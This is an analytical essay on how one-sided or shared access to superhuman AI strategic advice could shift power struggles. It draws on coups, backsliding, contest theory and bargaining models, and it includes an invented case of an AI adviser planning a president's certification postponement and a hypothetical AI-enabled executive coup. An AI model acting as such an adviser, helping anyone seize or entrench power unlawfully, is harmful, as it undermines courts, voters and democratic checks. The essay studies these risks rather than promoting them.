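# One-sided and shared access to superhuman AI strategic advice in struggles for power

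## What strategic advice is, and why it matters who else has it

A strategic adviser is an AI system that someone asks to plan, forecast and recommend moves in a contest for political power. Rulers and their opponents have always relied on human counsellors for this work, but AI systems may come to do it better than any human. The value of this advice depends on who else has it. Even with identical recommendations, a president whose rivals have only human lawyers and pollsters is in a different position from one whose rivals can consult an equally good system. Work on this question draws on political science research into how leaders seize power, the economics of contests, and newer work on access to the most capable AI models.

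### A disputed election

In an invented republic, the president has lost re-election by 20,000 votes, according to the provisional count, and he claims fraud in two provinces. A coalition of three opposition parties claims victory and expects to take office, though the parties agree on little else. The electoral commission has ten days to certify the result. The president is the incumbent (the person who holds office), and the coalition is the challenger (the group trying to replace him).

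Suppose first that only the president has a strategic adviser better than any human. Overnight it reads the electoral code and finds a clause, unused for decades, that lets the interior minister postpone certification wherever there is "public disorder". It estimates that the smallest opposition party would leave the coalition in return for two ministries. It recommends issuing the postponement on a Friday evening, because the constitutional court does not sit again until Tuesday, and it drafts the decree, the legal brief and the televised speech. The coalition's lawyers learn of the clause from the news. By the time they file a challenge, certification has been postponed in two provinces and the smallest party is negotiating with the president. The president has one-sided access, meaning that one contestant has a much better adviser than any rival. In the extreme form, called exclusive access,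 only a few people can use the most capable systems.

If the coalition also has an adviser of the same quality, that adviser picks out the same clause on the first day as the president's best opening. The coalition asks the court for an injunction on Thursday, and the three party leaders sign a public pledge that would embarrass any of them who broke it. The president's adviser is as good as before, but it foresees both replies and now rates the postponement, previously its best plan, a poor gamble. In this case access is symmetric, meaning that all the contestants that matter have advisers of comparable quality.

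An adviser can make the president better off in two senses. The table helps to separate them with made-up numbers for his chance of staying in office.

| | Coalition has no adviser | Coalition has an adviser |
|---|---|---|
| President has no adviser | 40% | 15% |
| President has an adviser | 70% | 40% |

Absolute advantage is how much better a contestant does with an adviser than without one, assuming nothing changes for its rivals. The president's absolute advantage is 30 percentage points against an unadvised coalition and 25 against an advised one. Relative advantage is how much better a contestant's advice is than its rivals' advice. The president has a large relative advantage when only he has an adviser and none when both sides have one. His adviser still helps him in the second case, since he would fall from 40% to 15% if he alone gave it up.

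The chance returns to exactly 40% only because of the numbers chosen for the example. Equal advice might favour whoever commands the police, or whoever has the law on their side. Economists study such questions with a contest success function, a formula that calculates each side's chance of winning from the strengths of all the sides.

### Coups, executive coups and backsliding

The president in the invented case may or may not be breaking the law. The terms for seizures of power differ mainly in whether the attempt is legal, who makes it, and how fast it happens.

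A coup is an illegal attempt by people inside the state or the military elite to seize executive power. The news site Asia Times gives as the classic example the Chilean army's overthrow of Salvador Allende in 1973, under General Augusto Pinochet. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) compared 14 earlier datasets to arrive at a standard definition, which requires an open attempt against the chief executive. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The Soviet plotters of 1991 failed by that test because they deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days. An attempt can count even if nobody dies, and most coups are bloodless. Plots and rumours do not count, partly because governments have reasons to invent them. Powell and Thyne still update their list, which now includes an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026.

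Their definition leaves out leaders who already hold office. In an executive coup, or self-coup, such a leader seizes unlawful power, typically by coercing or closing another branch of government (Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze, 2022, *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt*). On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Within hours, lawmakers broke through the blockade and voted to repeal the decree (ABC News, 2026, *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). Counts of self-coups vary widely. *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt* identifies 31 since the middle of the twentieth century, while *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith, 2024) finds 147 between 1950 and 2022 and notes that existing datasets disagree badly.

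Backsliding, used here to mean the step-by-step removal of checks on a leader, often by formally legal means, is slower. Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, uses the word more broadly, for any weakening of democratic institutions by the state, including coups, and calls the step-by-step kind "executive aggrandizement". Her main example is Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, where elected officials or voters approved every step. In 2010 voters approved two dozen constitutional changes, one of which let the president name 14 of the 17 judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law gave the justice minister power to appoint members of the council that oversees judges, and within six months more than 3,000 sitting judges had lost their posts.

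This slower route now matters most in democracies. Niger was the only democracy to suffer an executive coup between 2000 and 2013, by Bermeo's count. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 44 countries moving towards autocracy in 2025, up from 12 in 2005, though this includes autocracies that are growing harsher. Backsliding also involves more decisions that advice could inform, such as which court to change first, how to word a referendum and when to hold it.

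### Who can stop a seizure of power

Any of the following can get in the way, so it matters whether each has an adviser, and how good a one.

| Actor | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Incumbent | Faced with a coup, a lawful leader can refuse to resign, dismiss the plotters and call on loyal units. |
| Challengers | Opposition parties and candidates can contest elections, bring court cases, rally supporters and refuse side deals. |
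| Legislature | Members can vote down emergency decrees, withdraw confidence from a government or impeach a president. |
| Courts | Judges can rule a leader's acts unconstitutional and, in some countries, confirm an impeached leader's removal. |
| Military | Officers and soldiers can refuse unlawful orders or defend the lawful government against plotters. |
| Civil society | Citizens, unions and journalists can protest, strike, expose abuses and slow down security forces in the street. |
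| AI companies | They can train models to refuse help with a coup, monitor for misuse, cut off a user or offer other actors equal tools. |

In Seoul, it took several groups to defeat President Yoon's attempt to impose martial law. South Korea's constitution lets the National Assembly vote down martial law, but the members first had to reach the chamber. The Boston Globe's *How S. Korea democracy prevailed over reckless leader* reports that soldiers hesitated when angry citizens blocked them with their bare hands, which gave lawmakers, some from Yoon's own party, time to gather. *After the Verdict* (Draudt-Véjares, 2025) also credits civic resistance with halting the decree. Four months later, the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office by unanimously upholding his impeachment.

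The military probably matters most. Pion-Berlin and colleagues conclude that whether an executive coup succeeds depends on military backing, since a court ruling or an impeachment vote has little effect if the army sides with the leader. In their data, rulers of dictatorships succeeded in 18 of 21 attempts and presidents of democracies in 2 of 7. These are small numbers, and an army's support is not fixed in advance. In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, relays an argument from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* that soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side, so a coup's outcome depends on what each unit expects the others to do. A minority that appears to have already won can get a majority to go along with it, even if the majority would have preferred it to lose. If that is right, an accurate reading of other people's expectations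 would be very useful to plotters and to anyone trying to stop them.

### What an adviser supplies

Most of an adviser's work rests on forecasting how the generals, the judges or the smallest party in the coalition will react to a move and to one another. An AI system can use these forecasts to compare far more plans than a human staff would have time to think through. It can search statutes and old rulings for legal openings, as in the invented case, and advise on timing. It can also draft the decrees, briefs and speeches that a plan needs, and fast drafting matters when one side has ten days and the other has already filed.

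Yoon's attempt looks in hindsight like a failure of forecasting. He had prepared for it, but he seems to have misjudged his own soldiers and part of his own party, and a good adviser might have told him not to try. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 the Seoul High Court sentenced him to 23 years in prison, down from 30, over drone flights into North Korea. The court found that the flights were meant to provoke Pyongyang and create a pretext for martial law, though his lawyers say they answered North Korea's launches of trash-carrying balloons.

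Viktor Orbán had entrenched himself far more thoroughly, and he still lost Hungary's election on 12 April 2026 after 16 years in power. Chatham House's *Hungary election* (2026) attributes the defeat largely to his campaigning on war, Brussels and Ukraine while voters worried about stagnation, inflation and falling living standards. A strategic adviser could have pointed out this mismatch but could not have raised living standards by April.

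Advice does not supply soldiers, votes or legal authority, and a contestant who lacks them has to get them from people who may refuse. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, attempted a coup in 1962 and failed because, as Powell and Thyne note, he could not win support throughout the military. Better advice might have warned him of this, but it would not have given him troops. Even the president in the invented case needs an interior minister who will sign the postponement.

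When rival sides have soldiers, votes and some legal authority, the outcome can depend on how well they manoeuvre. On AXRP, Davidson describes executive coups as drawn-out power struggles with a lot of push and pull. He thinks the danger comes from the leader's side both controlling very capable AI and being able to deny its opponents anything similar. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which he wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, adds that if everyone had such capabilities, different actors could keep each other in check.

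### Capability and access in late 2026

By December 2026 the strongest AI systems work as agents, alone or in large teams. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Superhuman political strategy is a further step, which the whole inquiry into one-sided and shared access assumes. Skill in mathematics is poor evidence for it. A computer can check a proof, but a plan to split a coalition can be tried only once, against people who react to it, and nobody can rerun the crisis to see how a human adviser would have done. *Extreme power concentration*, from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, takes the danger seriously and counts superhuman strategy and persuasion among the possible routes to power, but calls a takeover of that kind "even more sci-fi" than one by automated armies.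 It also notes that mature democracies almost never suffer coups.

Who can use a given model depends first on how its developer releases it. An internal model stays inside the company that built it. A restricted model is available only to approved organisations, such as government agencies or selected firms. Anyone can use a public model, usually for a fee, but it runs on the company's servers and under the company's rules. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run it and no one can recall it. The same system can pass through several of these stages. Forethought reported in April 2025 that companies were already using models internally for months before releasing them to the public, and that employees could use "helpful-only" versions with few safety guardrails. The capability lag is the time between one group's first use of a given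 level of capability and another group's. A lag of a few months matters more the faster models improve.

Contestants can also get different help from the same model. One may have more inference compute (the computing power a trained model uses to work on a task), which would let it examine more plans in the same ten days. One may have better integration, meaning it has connected the model to its data, tools and staff and given the model authority to act. Unless a contestant runs an open-weight model on its own machines, it also depends on a provider, the company that builds or serves the model and can change, monitor or withdraw it. If the coalition in the invented republic subscribes to the same public model as the president, it will still have only a party budget to run the model and no access to the ministries' files, and the provider's largest customer may be the government.

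## Relative and absolute advantage when every side is advised

In the invented republic, the president had a 40% chance of staying in office both when neither side had an adviser and when both did. But according to contest theory, the branch of economics that studies rivals who spend effort to win a prize, only under fairly narrow conditions does advice stop mattering once everyone has it.

### Two formulas for the chance of winning

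The most common contest success function is the ratio form, which comes from Tullock's *Efficient Rent Seeking*, a 1980 paper reprinted in 2001. Tullock was studying rent-seeking, the effort that firms and lobbies spend to win privileges from government. For two contestants the formula is:

p = A^m / (A^m + B^m)

Here p is one side's chance of winning, A is that side's strength and B is its rival's. Strength can mean money, troops, campaign staff or a blend of these, as long as both sides are measured on the same scale. The exponent m, which is above zero, sets how much a lead in strength matters. A side four times as strong as its rival wins 67% of the time if m is 0.5, 80% if m is 1 and 94% if m is 2. *The theory of contests* (Corchón, 2007) uses the formula with m = 1 for two parties that compete for office through advertising.

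Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed an alternative, the difference form:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(B − A)))

The letters p, A and B mean the same as before, e is the constant 2.718..., and k is how sensitive the result is to the gap between the two strengths. Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to suit a fight on open ground with full information, and the difference form to do better where the losers have refuges, information is poor and the winners get tired or distracted. A side with no strength is certain to lose to any rival that has some in the ratio form, but in the difference form it keeps some chance of winning, or some share of the prize. Much of politics looks closer to the difference form, since a beaten party usually keeps some seats, donors and friendly newspapers.

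Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, derived both formulas from axioms. The ratio form is based on the assumption that multiplying every side's strength by the same number does not change their chances, and the difference form on the assumption that adding the same amount to every side's strength does not change them. *New contest success functions* (2014) calls these properties scale invariance and translation invariance, and describes a family of formulas that mix the two.

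### When equal advice cancels out

Hirshleifer notes that one could multiply each side's resources by a coefficient for how effectively it uses them. A strategic adviser could change this coefficient, though it might instead add to a side's strength rather than multiply it. The table shows both cases, with m and k set to 1.

| Starting strengths | Effect of advice | Weaker side's chance |
|---|---|---|
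| Ratio form, 1 against 4 | No advice | 20% |
| | Multiplies only the weaker side by 4 | 50% |
| | Multiplies both sides by 4 | 20% |
| | Adds 4 to both sides | 38% |
| Difference form, 1 against 2 | No advice | 27% |
| | Multiplies both sides by 4 | 2% |
| | Adds 4 to both sides | 27% |

In the ratio form, a side with strength 1 facing a side with strength 4 has a 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, chance of winning. If an adviser quadruples the weaker side's strength alone, the contest becomes even. If the stronger side gets the same adviser, the strengths become 4 and 16, and the weaker side's chance returns to 20%. But if advice adds 4 to each side, the strengths become 5 and 8, and the weaker side's chance rises to 5/13, or about 38%. In the difference form, by contrast, adding the same amount to both sides changes nothing, while multiplying both strengths by 4 quadruples the gap and nearly eliminates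 the weaker side's chance of winning.

Which of these is closer to the truth depends on what the adviser does. Advice that helps a party get more out of its existing lawyers and volunteers multiplies what it already has, so a large party gains more in absolute terms. Competent legal analysis is more like an addition, and it adds more for a small opposition party than for a ministry whose two hundred lawyers already provided most of it.

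Even within the ratio form, giving both sides the same adviser leaves the odds unchanged only if it multiplies their strengths by the same factor. If it multiplies one side's strength by a and the other's by b, the first side's odds of winning are multiplied by (a/b)^m. Suppose the stronger side holds emergency powers and gains more from advice about them, so that the adviser quadruples its strength but only doubles the weaker side's. The weaker side's chance then falls from 20% to 11%, although both sides have identical systems. The invented republic roughly fits the case in which both sides gain by the same factor. Strengths of 2 for the president and 3 for the coalition, with an adviser that multiplies either by 3.6, reproduce all four of its percentages to within a point.

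As in the invented republic, each side keeps an absolute advantage from its adviser even when the two advisers cancel each other out. In the ratio example, a weaker side without an adviser would win only 6% of the time against a rival that had one.

Advice could also change m. In *Contest Functions*, Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2012) interpret m as a measure of noise. When m is close to zero, the two sides have nearly equal chances, and as m grows without limit, the stronger side's chance of winning approaches 100%. Good advisers on both sides might raise m, because strong contestants often lose through blunders that an adviser would catch. If equally good advice raised m from 1 to 2 and left the strengths at 1 and 4, the weaker side's chance of winning would drop from 20% to about 6%.

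People outside the contest between the two advised sides can also lose. Suppose that two factions with strengths of 1 and 4 face a third with strength 5, in the ratio form with m = 1. Their chances of winning are 10%, 40% and 50%. If the two smaller factions each get an adviser that quadruples their strength and the largest does not, the chances become 16%, 64% and 20%. The odds between the two advised factions are still 1 to 4, but both have gained at the expense of the third. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, describe a version of the formula in which a draw is possible, as if "Nature" were an extra contestant of fixed strength. Similarly, multiplying the strength of the human contestants makes a draw less likely, which matters where a draw means that the existing constitution survives.

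Equal access to advice cancels out if the advice multiplies every contestant's strength by the same factor in a ratio contest (or adds the same amount in a difference contest), leaves the noise unchanged, and reaches everyone who matters. There is little evidence on how often real struggles meet these conditions. Garfinkel and Skaperdas wrote in 2006 that they knew of no empirical estimates of these contest functions for armed conflict, and a later survey by Jia and colleagues discusses why such estimates are hard to make. The formulas are useful for identifying the assumptions behind a claim about equal advice, but they cannot predict the outcome of a particular crisis.

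### Perfect play and the starting position

Game theory offers a separate reason to think that skill cancels out. A contest is zero-sum if one side's gain is always the other's loss. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-sided zero-sum game with finitely many moves has a value, an average result that each side can guarantee itself however well the other plays.

Suppose the president of the invented republic can either postpone certification or try to buy off the smallest opposition party, and the coalition has time to prepare for only one of these. The table gives his chance of staying in office.

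| | Coalition prepares a court case | Coalition secures the smallest party |
|---|---|---|
| President postpones certification | 20% | 60% |
| President approaches the smallest party | 50% | 30% |

If either side were predictable, the other would take advantage of it, so both do best to choose at random. The president postpones certification with a probability of one third, and the coalition tosses a fair coin. Each plan holds the president's chance at 40% whatever the other side does. Once the coalition follows its plan, even a much cleverer adviser could not raise the president's chance.

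Changing the numbers in the table can still change the result, and those numbers depend on resources and rules. If the constitutional court could meet at weekends, postponing certification might give the president only a 10% or 40% chance instead of 20% or 60%. The value of the game would then fall to 34%, with no change in anybody's skill. Advice is useful when the opponent makes mistakes. If the coalition's lawyers always prepare a court case, the president has a 50% chance, so an adviser that corrected this habit would improve the coalition's chance by ten percentage points.

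This argument is about perfect play, but an adviser can be far better than any human without being perfect. A real political crisis has far too many possible moves to search exhaustively. The slightly better of two superhuman advisers could still exploit the other's errors, and nobody knows how quickly that advantage would shrink as both improved.

Most struggles for power also involve more than two sides, and von Neumann's guarantee does not extend to them. If any two of three parties can form a government, each pair can do well by excluding the third, and no amount of reasoning can determine which pair will do so. Hidden information causes a different problem. A two-sided zero-sum game can still have a value when the players hold secrets, but those secrets are part of the starting position, so a president who reads the intelligence service's files keeps that advantage when his opponents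 get an equally good adviser.

Politics is rarely zero-sum. A civil war can leave both factions worse off than a deal would have, and an orderly handover can suit both. When a contest isn't zero-sum, perfect play by every side may lead to any of several quite different outcomes. If soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side, as Naunihal Singh argues, a garrison may stand by the government because everyone expects it to, or desert because everyone expects that instead. Giving every colonel the same excellent adviser would not determine which happens.

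### Why rivals fight when a deal would be cheaper

Since fighting is costly, rivals should usually find a settlement that both prefer. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asks why they sometimes fail to. Suppose that A and B dispute a prize worth 1, that A would win a fight with probability p, and that fighting would cost them c_A and c_B. Fighting is then worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. If neither side likes gambling for its own sake, both prefer any deal that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range.

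Fearon's example uses $100. Each side can pay $20 to fight and has an even chance of winning the whole sum, so fighting is worth $30 to each, and both are better off with any split that gives each more than $30. Similarly, if the president has a 40% chance of winning a showdown that would do each side damage equal to a tenth of what is at stake, both sides should prefer any agreement that gives his party between 30% and 50% of it. The presidency itself is hard to divide, but the sides can bargain over ministries, budgets and an amnesty, and Fearon doubts that indivisible prizes are often what prevents a deal.

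Fearon was writing about states, which have no higher authority to enforce their agreements. Within a country, courts normally do that. But when factions are struggling over who will control the courts and the police, they are in much the same position as states. Fearon finds two main reasons why rational rivals might still fight. They may have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to a deal. Shared advice would affect these two problems differently.

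### Whether shared advice makes deals easier

The case for shared advice is strongest when the sides disagree about who would win. In the $100 example, if each side were certain of victory, each would value a fight at $80 and no split could satisfy both. If they were less overconfident and each put its chance of winning at 65%, each would want at least $45, so a deal would still be possible. At 75%, each would want at least $55, and no deal would be possible.

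Fearon lists three sources of such disagreements. Leaders may be carried away by emotion, their analysts may draw different conclusions from the same facts because the world is complicated, or each side may know things the other does not. Only the last counts as rational in his strict sense. He suspects, though, that ordinary limits on reasoning may cause more of the disagreement about relative power than secrets do. If secrets were often the cause, a government facing an unexpectedly stubborn opponent should conclude that its own chances of victory were worse than it had thought. Fearon knew of no clear case of a government doing this in any international crisis.

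If he is right, shared superhuman advice could remove much of the problem. Two advisers working from the same public facts should reach similar estimates, and each faction would hear an unwelcome forecast from its own adviser, which is harder to dismiss as propaganda. But leaders would have to believe the advice, and a president who surrounds himself with flatterers could ignore his adviser or instruct it to be optimistic.

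Private information is harder to deal with. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. Telling the Russians this would not have helped, because they would have had no reason to believe it, and revealing the plan of attack would have ruined it. Better analysis in St Petersburg might have brought the two sides' estimates closer, but only as far as the evidence available there allowed.

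A rival's willingness to fight is also private, and uncertainty about it can cause a conflict even when everyone agrees on who would win. Suppose that the president and the coalition have equal chances in a fight over $100. Fighting would cost him $10 and the coalition either $10 or $40, which he thinks are equally likely. A demand for $60 is safe, because the coalition would get $40 by accepting and could expect no more from fighting. If he demands $90, a coalition with high costs gives in and one with low costs fights, which leaves him with $65 on average. He therefore does better to demand $90, which leads to a fight half the time.

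An adviser that could tell which kind of coalition he faced would prevent that fight. But the coalition has good reason to look tougher than it is, and its own adviser would help. Fearon proves that in a model of this kind, statements that involve no risk or sacrifice for the speaker leave the risk of war unchanged. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". To be believed, a threat has to involve a step that a bluffer would be unwilling to take, such as mobilising troops, and such steps can themselves start the conflict. Even with equal access, it is an open question whether advisers would be better at bluffing or at seeing through bluffs.

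Even when neither side has any secrets, the advantage of moving first can create a commitment problem. If A would win with probability p_f by striking first and only p_s by waiting, no peaceful agreement can hold once p_f − p_s exceeds the two sides' combined costs of fighting, measured as a share of the amount in dispute. Suppose two sides dispute $100, fighting would cost each $20, and each would win 75% of the time by moving first and 25% by waiting. Any split of the money then leaves at least one side tempted to attack. Advice that makes surprise moves more effective narrows the range of stable deals, while advice that makes them easier to foresee widens it. Which effect is larger depends on whether plotters or defenders gain more from the advice.

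Expected shifts in power cause another kind of commitment problem. A side that is getting stronger cannot credibly promise not to demand more later, so its rival may prefer to fight now. In Fearon's model, where A is the side getting stronger, B attacks if δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)². Here p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning now and later, δ is a number between 0 and 1 for how much next year counts compared with this year, and c_B is the harm a fight would do to B, measured in years of holding the whole prize. If δ is 0.9, p₁ is 40% and c_B is 2, B attacks when it expects A's chance to rise above about 47%. That seven-point shift is small compared with the effect of the adviser in the invented republic.

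This gives shared access an advantage. A faction that expects its rival to get a much better adviser next year has a reason to act before then, but that reason disappears if both will get the same improvements at the same time. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a related point about states racing to build superintelligence: advantage is relative, so when capabilities improve gradually, rivals can develop their own and keep up. Fearon argues that a rising power may gain by giving away some of its new strength to avoid an attack. By that logic, a faction with a temporary lead in advice might do well to share that advice.

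Some concessions are dangerous because they give the other side more power. Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands in 1939, partly because the Finns expected Stalin to use them to press for more. In domestic politics, handing over the interior ministry is a similar concession. An adviser could suggest a staged handover in which neither side is exposed for long, but it could not make the new minister keep his word.

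Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are somewhat more hopeful about this. They think very capable AI might help countries monitor agreements and make binding commitments, and might be less prone to the emotions and errors that distort human judgement. They also point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Two sides could disagree about which has the better system, and both could go to war expecting to win. Symmetric access would therefore make agreement easier mainly when each side can see that access is symmetric. If each faction suspects the other of holding a better system in reserve, advice becomes another source of overconfidence.

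Even someone who understood all this accurately could not predict which crises will turn violent. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether war breaks out is partly a matter of chance. A settlement can also be bad for people who are not part of it. With excellent advice, the president and the smallest opposition party might agree to share the ministries and cancel the next election.

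### Paying to stand still

When every side buys advice only because its rivals have it, all of them may end up with the same chances of winning as before, but less money. Suppose holding office is worth $100 million to either side in the invented republic, and an adviser costs $10 million, including the staff and computing power to run it. Without advisers, the president's 40% chance is worth $40 million and the coalition's 60% is worth $60 million. Each side gains by buying an adviser, whatever the other does. If the president alone bought one, the value of his position would rise from $40 million to $60 million after costs. If the coalition already had one, buying his own would raise it from $15 million to $30 million. So both buy, their chances return to 40% and 60%, and they are left with $30 million and $50 million. With these numbers, both would still buy at any price below $25 million.

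Garfinkel and Skaperdas work out how much rivals spend when they can choose any amount. In the ratio form, with m no greater than 1, two identical contestants together spend a fraction m/2 of the prize. For a prize of $100 and m = 1, each spends $25 and still has an even chance of winning. Both would be $25 better off if they agreed to spend nothing and split the prize. A higher m makes each dollar more effective, which leads contestants to spend more, so advisers that reduced the role of luck could increase spending. Total spending also rises with the number of contestants. With m = 1, three identical rivals together spend two thirds of the prize, and ten spend 90% of it.

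These are still less than the whole prize. Much of the early work on rent-seeking assumed that contestants would together spend as much as the prize was worth, and Tullock argued that this need not happen. Not all of the spending is wasted, either. An adviser that persuades a government to drop an unworkable policy benefits people outside the contest, and the subscription fee is income to the company that sells it. The social loss is the skilled labour, electricity and computing power that could have gone to more useful work.

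A side with fewer resources does not necessarily put proportionally less into a fight. In one of the models that Garfinkel and Skaperdas review, each side divides its resources between producing goods and fighting over the total. When m = 1, two sides with resources of 100 and 60 both put 40 into the fight and have equal chances of winning. The poorer side has less to lose by giving up production. A small party might likewise spend a larger share of its budget on advice than the government does, although this would not make up for a large enough difference in computing budgets.

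A truce in which neither side spends anything is impossible in the ratio form, because one side could then win the whole prize by spending the smallest amount. It is possible in Hirshleifer's difference form, where a first dollar buys only a small improvement. With a prize of 100 and a sensitivity k of 0.04, neither side gains by starting to spend. An adviser that made everyone's spending four times as effective would in effect raise k to 0.16. The first dollar would then return about four dollars, and the truce would end. Shared advice can therefore start a spending race between rivals who had left each other alone.

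Whether the president and the coalition could agree to stop depends on what they want. Katzke and Futerman describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which states would rather all hold back than win, because of the danger of war, of losing control of the system and of wrecking their own political order. On their account, states race only if they expect others to, so reliable inspection would be enough to stop them. The president and the coalition, however, would each rather be the only side with an adviser than have neither side use one, so each would need to fear punishment as well as discovery. Inspection would also be harder, because a party can use the same subscription to draft a budget speech and to plan an emergency decree, whereas Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian uses of AI.

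## How a lead in advice could be turned into political power

The president of the invented republic gains most from his adviser when he alone has one. To stay in office, though, he has to turn its better plans into votes, allies, court rulings or the obedience of soldiers before the coalition gets an equally good adviser. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* that someone could do this even in an established democracy. Much of their argument concerns AI systems that control weapons or have hidden loyalties, but the part about exclusive access doesn't depend on either.

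### The exclusive-access argument

Few organisations can build the strongest systems. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever topped the leaderboard for GPQA Diamond, a hard test of scientific knowledge. Davidson and his co-authors expect the number of leading projects to fall, partly because training costs are rising quickly. They cite an estimate that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. The first project to automate AI research might also pull away from the others, or a government might merge several projects into one for security. A project with a big enough head start could then prolong its lead by buying more chips or lobbying for restrictions on its competitors.

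The 2025 leaderboard is documented, but the prediction that the field would shrink had not come true a year later. Cotra wrote in *Could a company overpower nations?* (June 2026) that the same three companies had been within a few months of one another for the previous couple of years.

Access could narrow further inside a leading project. Forethought expects companies to tighten the rules on who may use their newest models as the models become more dangerous. A chief executive might avoid the limits on staff by saying that they slow him down, and a head of state might demand the same freedom on grounds of national security. Companies also give researchers access because they need their work, and that reason disappears once AI systems do the research. All this is an inference from the authority that executives and presidents already have. In 2025, access was much more open, and many employees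 used the best models.

Outsiders might not know how far ahead the leaders were. According to Forethought, in April 2025 companies had no duty to disclose publicly what their internal models could do, and a small group with automated research could keep improving a model without involving anyone else. Later events give this some support. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes a "morally binding" commitment that AI executives signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. The commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. It would not reveal a hidden lead, though statutes can demand more than a pledge does.

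Forethought suggests that a leader with exclusive access to superhuman AI advice could win elections by large margins, form valuable alliances, exploit legal loopholes, and dismantle checks on his power while plausibly denying that he had planned to. He could also shape what people believe about who is winning, which matters a great deal if soldiers join whichever side they expect to win.

Human strategists already do all of this work, but how much a superhuman adviser could improve the results is conjecture. The authors acknowledge that "It's not clear how much of an advantage AI will have over humans". They still recommend sharing such capabilities widely, because the harm could be great if only one actor had them.

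In one hypothetical executive coup, a head of state brings all of his country's leading AI development under a new agency, citing national security. He becomes the only politician with a huge workforce of superhuman strategists, lawyers and persuaders, and his party wins landslide victories. He puts the population under surveillance, takes selected opponents to court, and uses a crisis of his own making to invoke emergency powers. Eventually so few checks remain that he can replace the legislature with a body of his own without serious resistance.

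Until the final act, much of this story resembles the backsliding that Bermeo described in Turkey. The story has no dates, so it is unclear whether the leader could finish before anyone caught up. He also has a good deal besides advice, since he already holds office when the story begins, commands the state's agencies, and has the power to take over an entire industry. An adviser could tell him in what order to use these advantages, but an opposition leader with the same adviser would have far less to work with.

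### Lead time and conversion time

The argument that a lead in advice could be turned into political power depends on three conditions. The lead must be large enough to change results. It must also last long enough for its holder to turn better advice into offices or force that they would keep even if everyone else caught up. Finally, rivals must fail to notice what is happening or fail to unite against it.

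Suppose the president gets his adviser on 1 January and the coalition gets an equally good one on 1 July. The table compares two ways he might use those six months.

| | Two-month process | Three-year process |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Postpone certification, win over the smallest party and form a government | Replace most of the constitutional court as its judges retire |
| Finished | 1 March, same year | 1 January, three years later |
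| Time with one-sided access | 2 months of 2 | 6 months of 36 |
| Time with both sides advised | None | 30 months |

With the two-month process, the president has a new government in place by March and another four months to entrench it. When the coalition's adviser arrives in July, it can only advise people who are already out of power. With the three-year process, the coalition has equally good advice for the last two and a half years. It can foresee the plan for the court, warn the judges who are thinking of retiring, and make the appointments an issue at the next election.

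In practice neither side would start using an adviser at full strength on the day it arrived. Call the president's own delay s, the length of the process c and the length of the lead L, and let d be the time that the coalition takes to put its adviser to work once it has one. The president finishes before he faces equal advice if:

s + c < L + d

If the president needs one month to get started, the lead lasts six months and the opposing coalition then takes three months to respond, he can complete any process shorter than eight months. He therefore has more time if the opposition is slow and less if his own office is disorganised.

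A superhuman adviser would save the most time where thinking and drafting were the slow part of a process. Forethought thinks an advanced system might do a month's or even a year's worth of thinking in a day. But if staff work takes up only six months of a three-year process, and judges' terms, hearings and election dates account for the other thirty months, the process would still take two and a half years even if the adviser did all the staff work instantly.

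Past attempts to seize power have lasted from hours to years. Yoon's attempt at martial law collapsed within hours, while the changes to Turkey's courts that Bermeo describes ran from 2010 to 2014. But slow processes can include fast steps, such as the mass removal of Turkish judges within six months of the 2014 law. A short lead might therefore be enough for a long project if the hardest step came early. If the president used his six-month lead to rewrite the election law in his favour, the coalition would have to compete under the new rules for the next two and a half years.

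The timeline also assumes that the president's adviser does not improve. If the president always gets each new model six months before the coalition does, then in July he gets a better adviser on the same day that the coalition gets his old one. He then has an advantage for the whole three years, and its size depends on how much better the advice from a six-month-newer model is. The difference may be small if the January model had already found every legal opening in the constitution. Cotra gives a reason to expect a large difference. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, the same few months produce a much larger gap in capability, and the leading company's systems could become vastly more powerful than those of its competitors. Rivals could not then make up a lead of a few months by waiting, but this argument rests on a forecast of how sharply research will accelerate.

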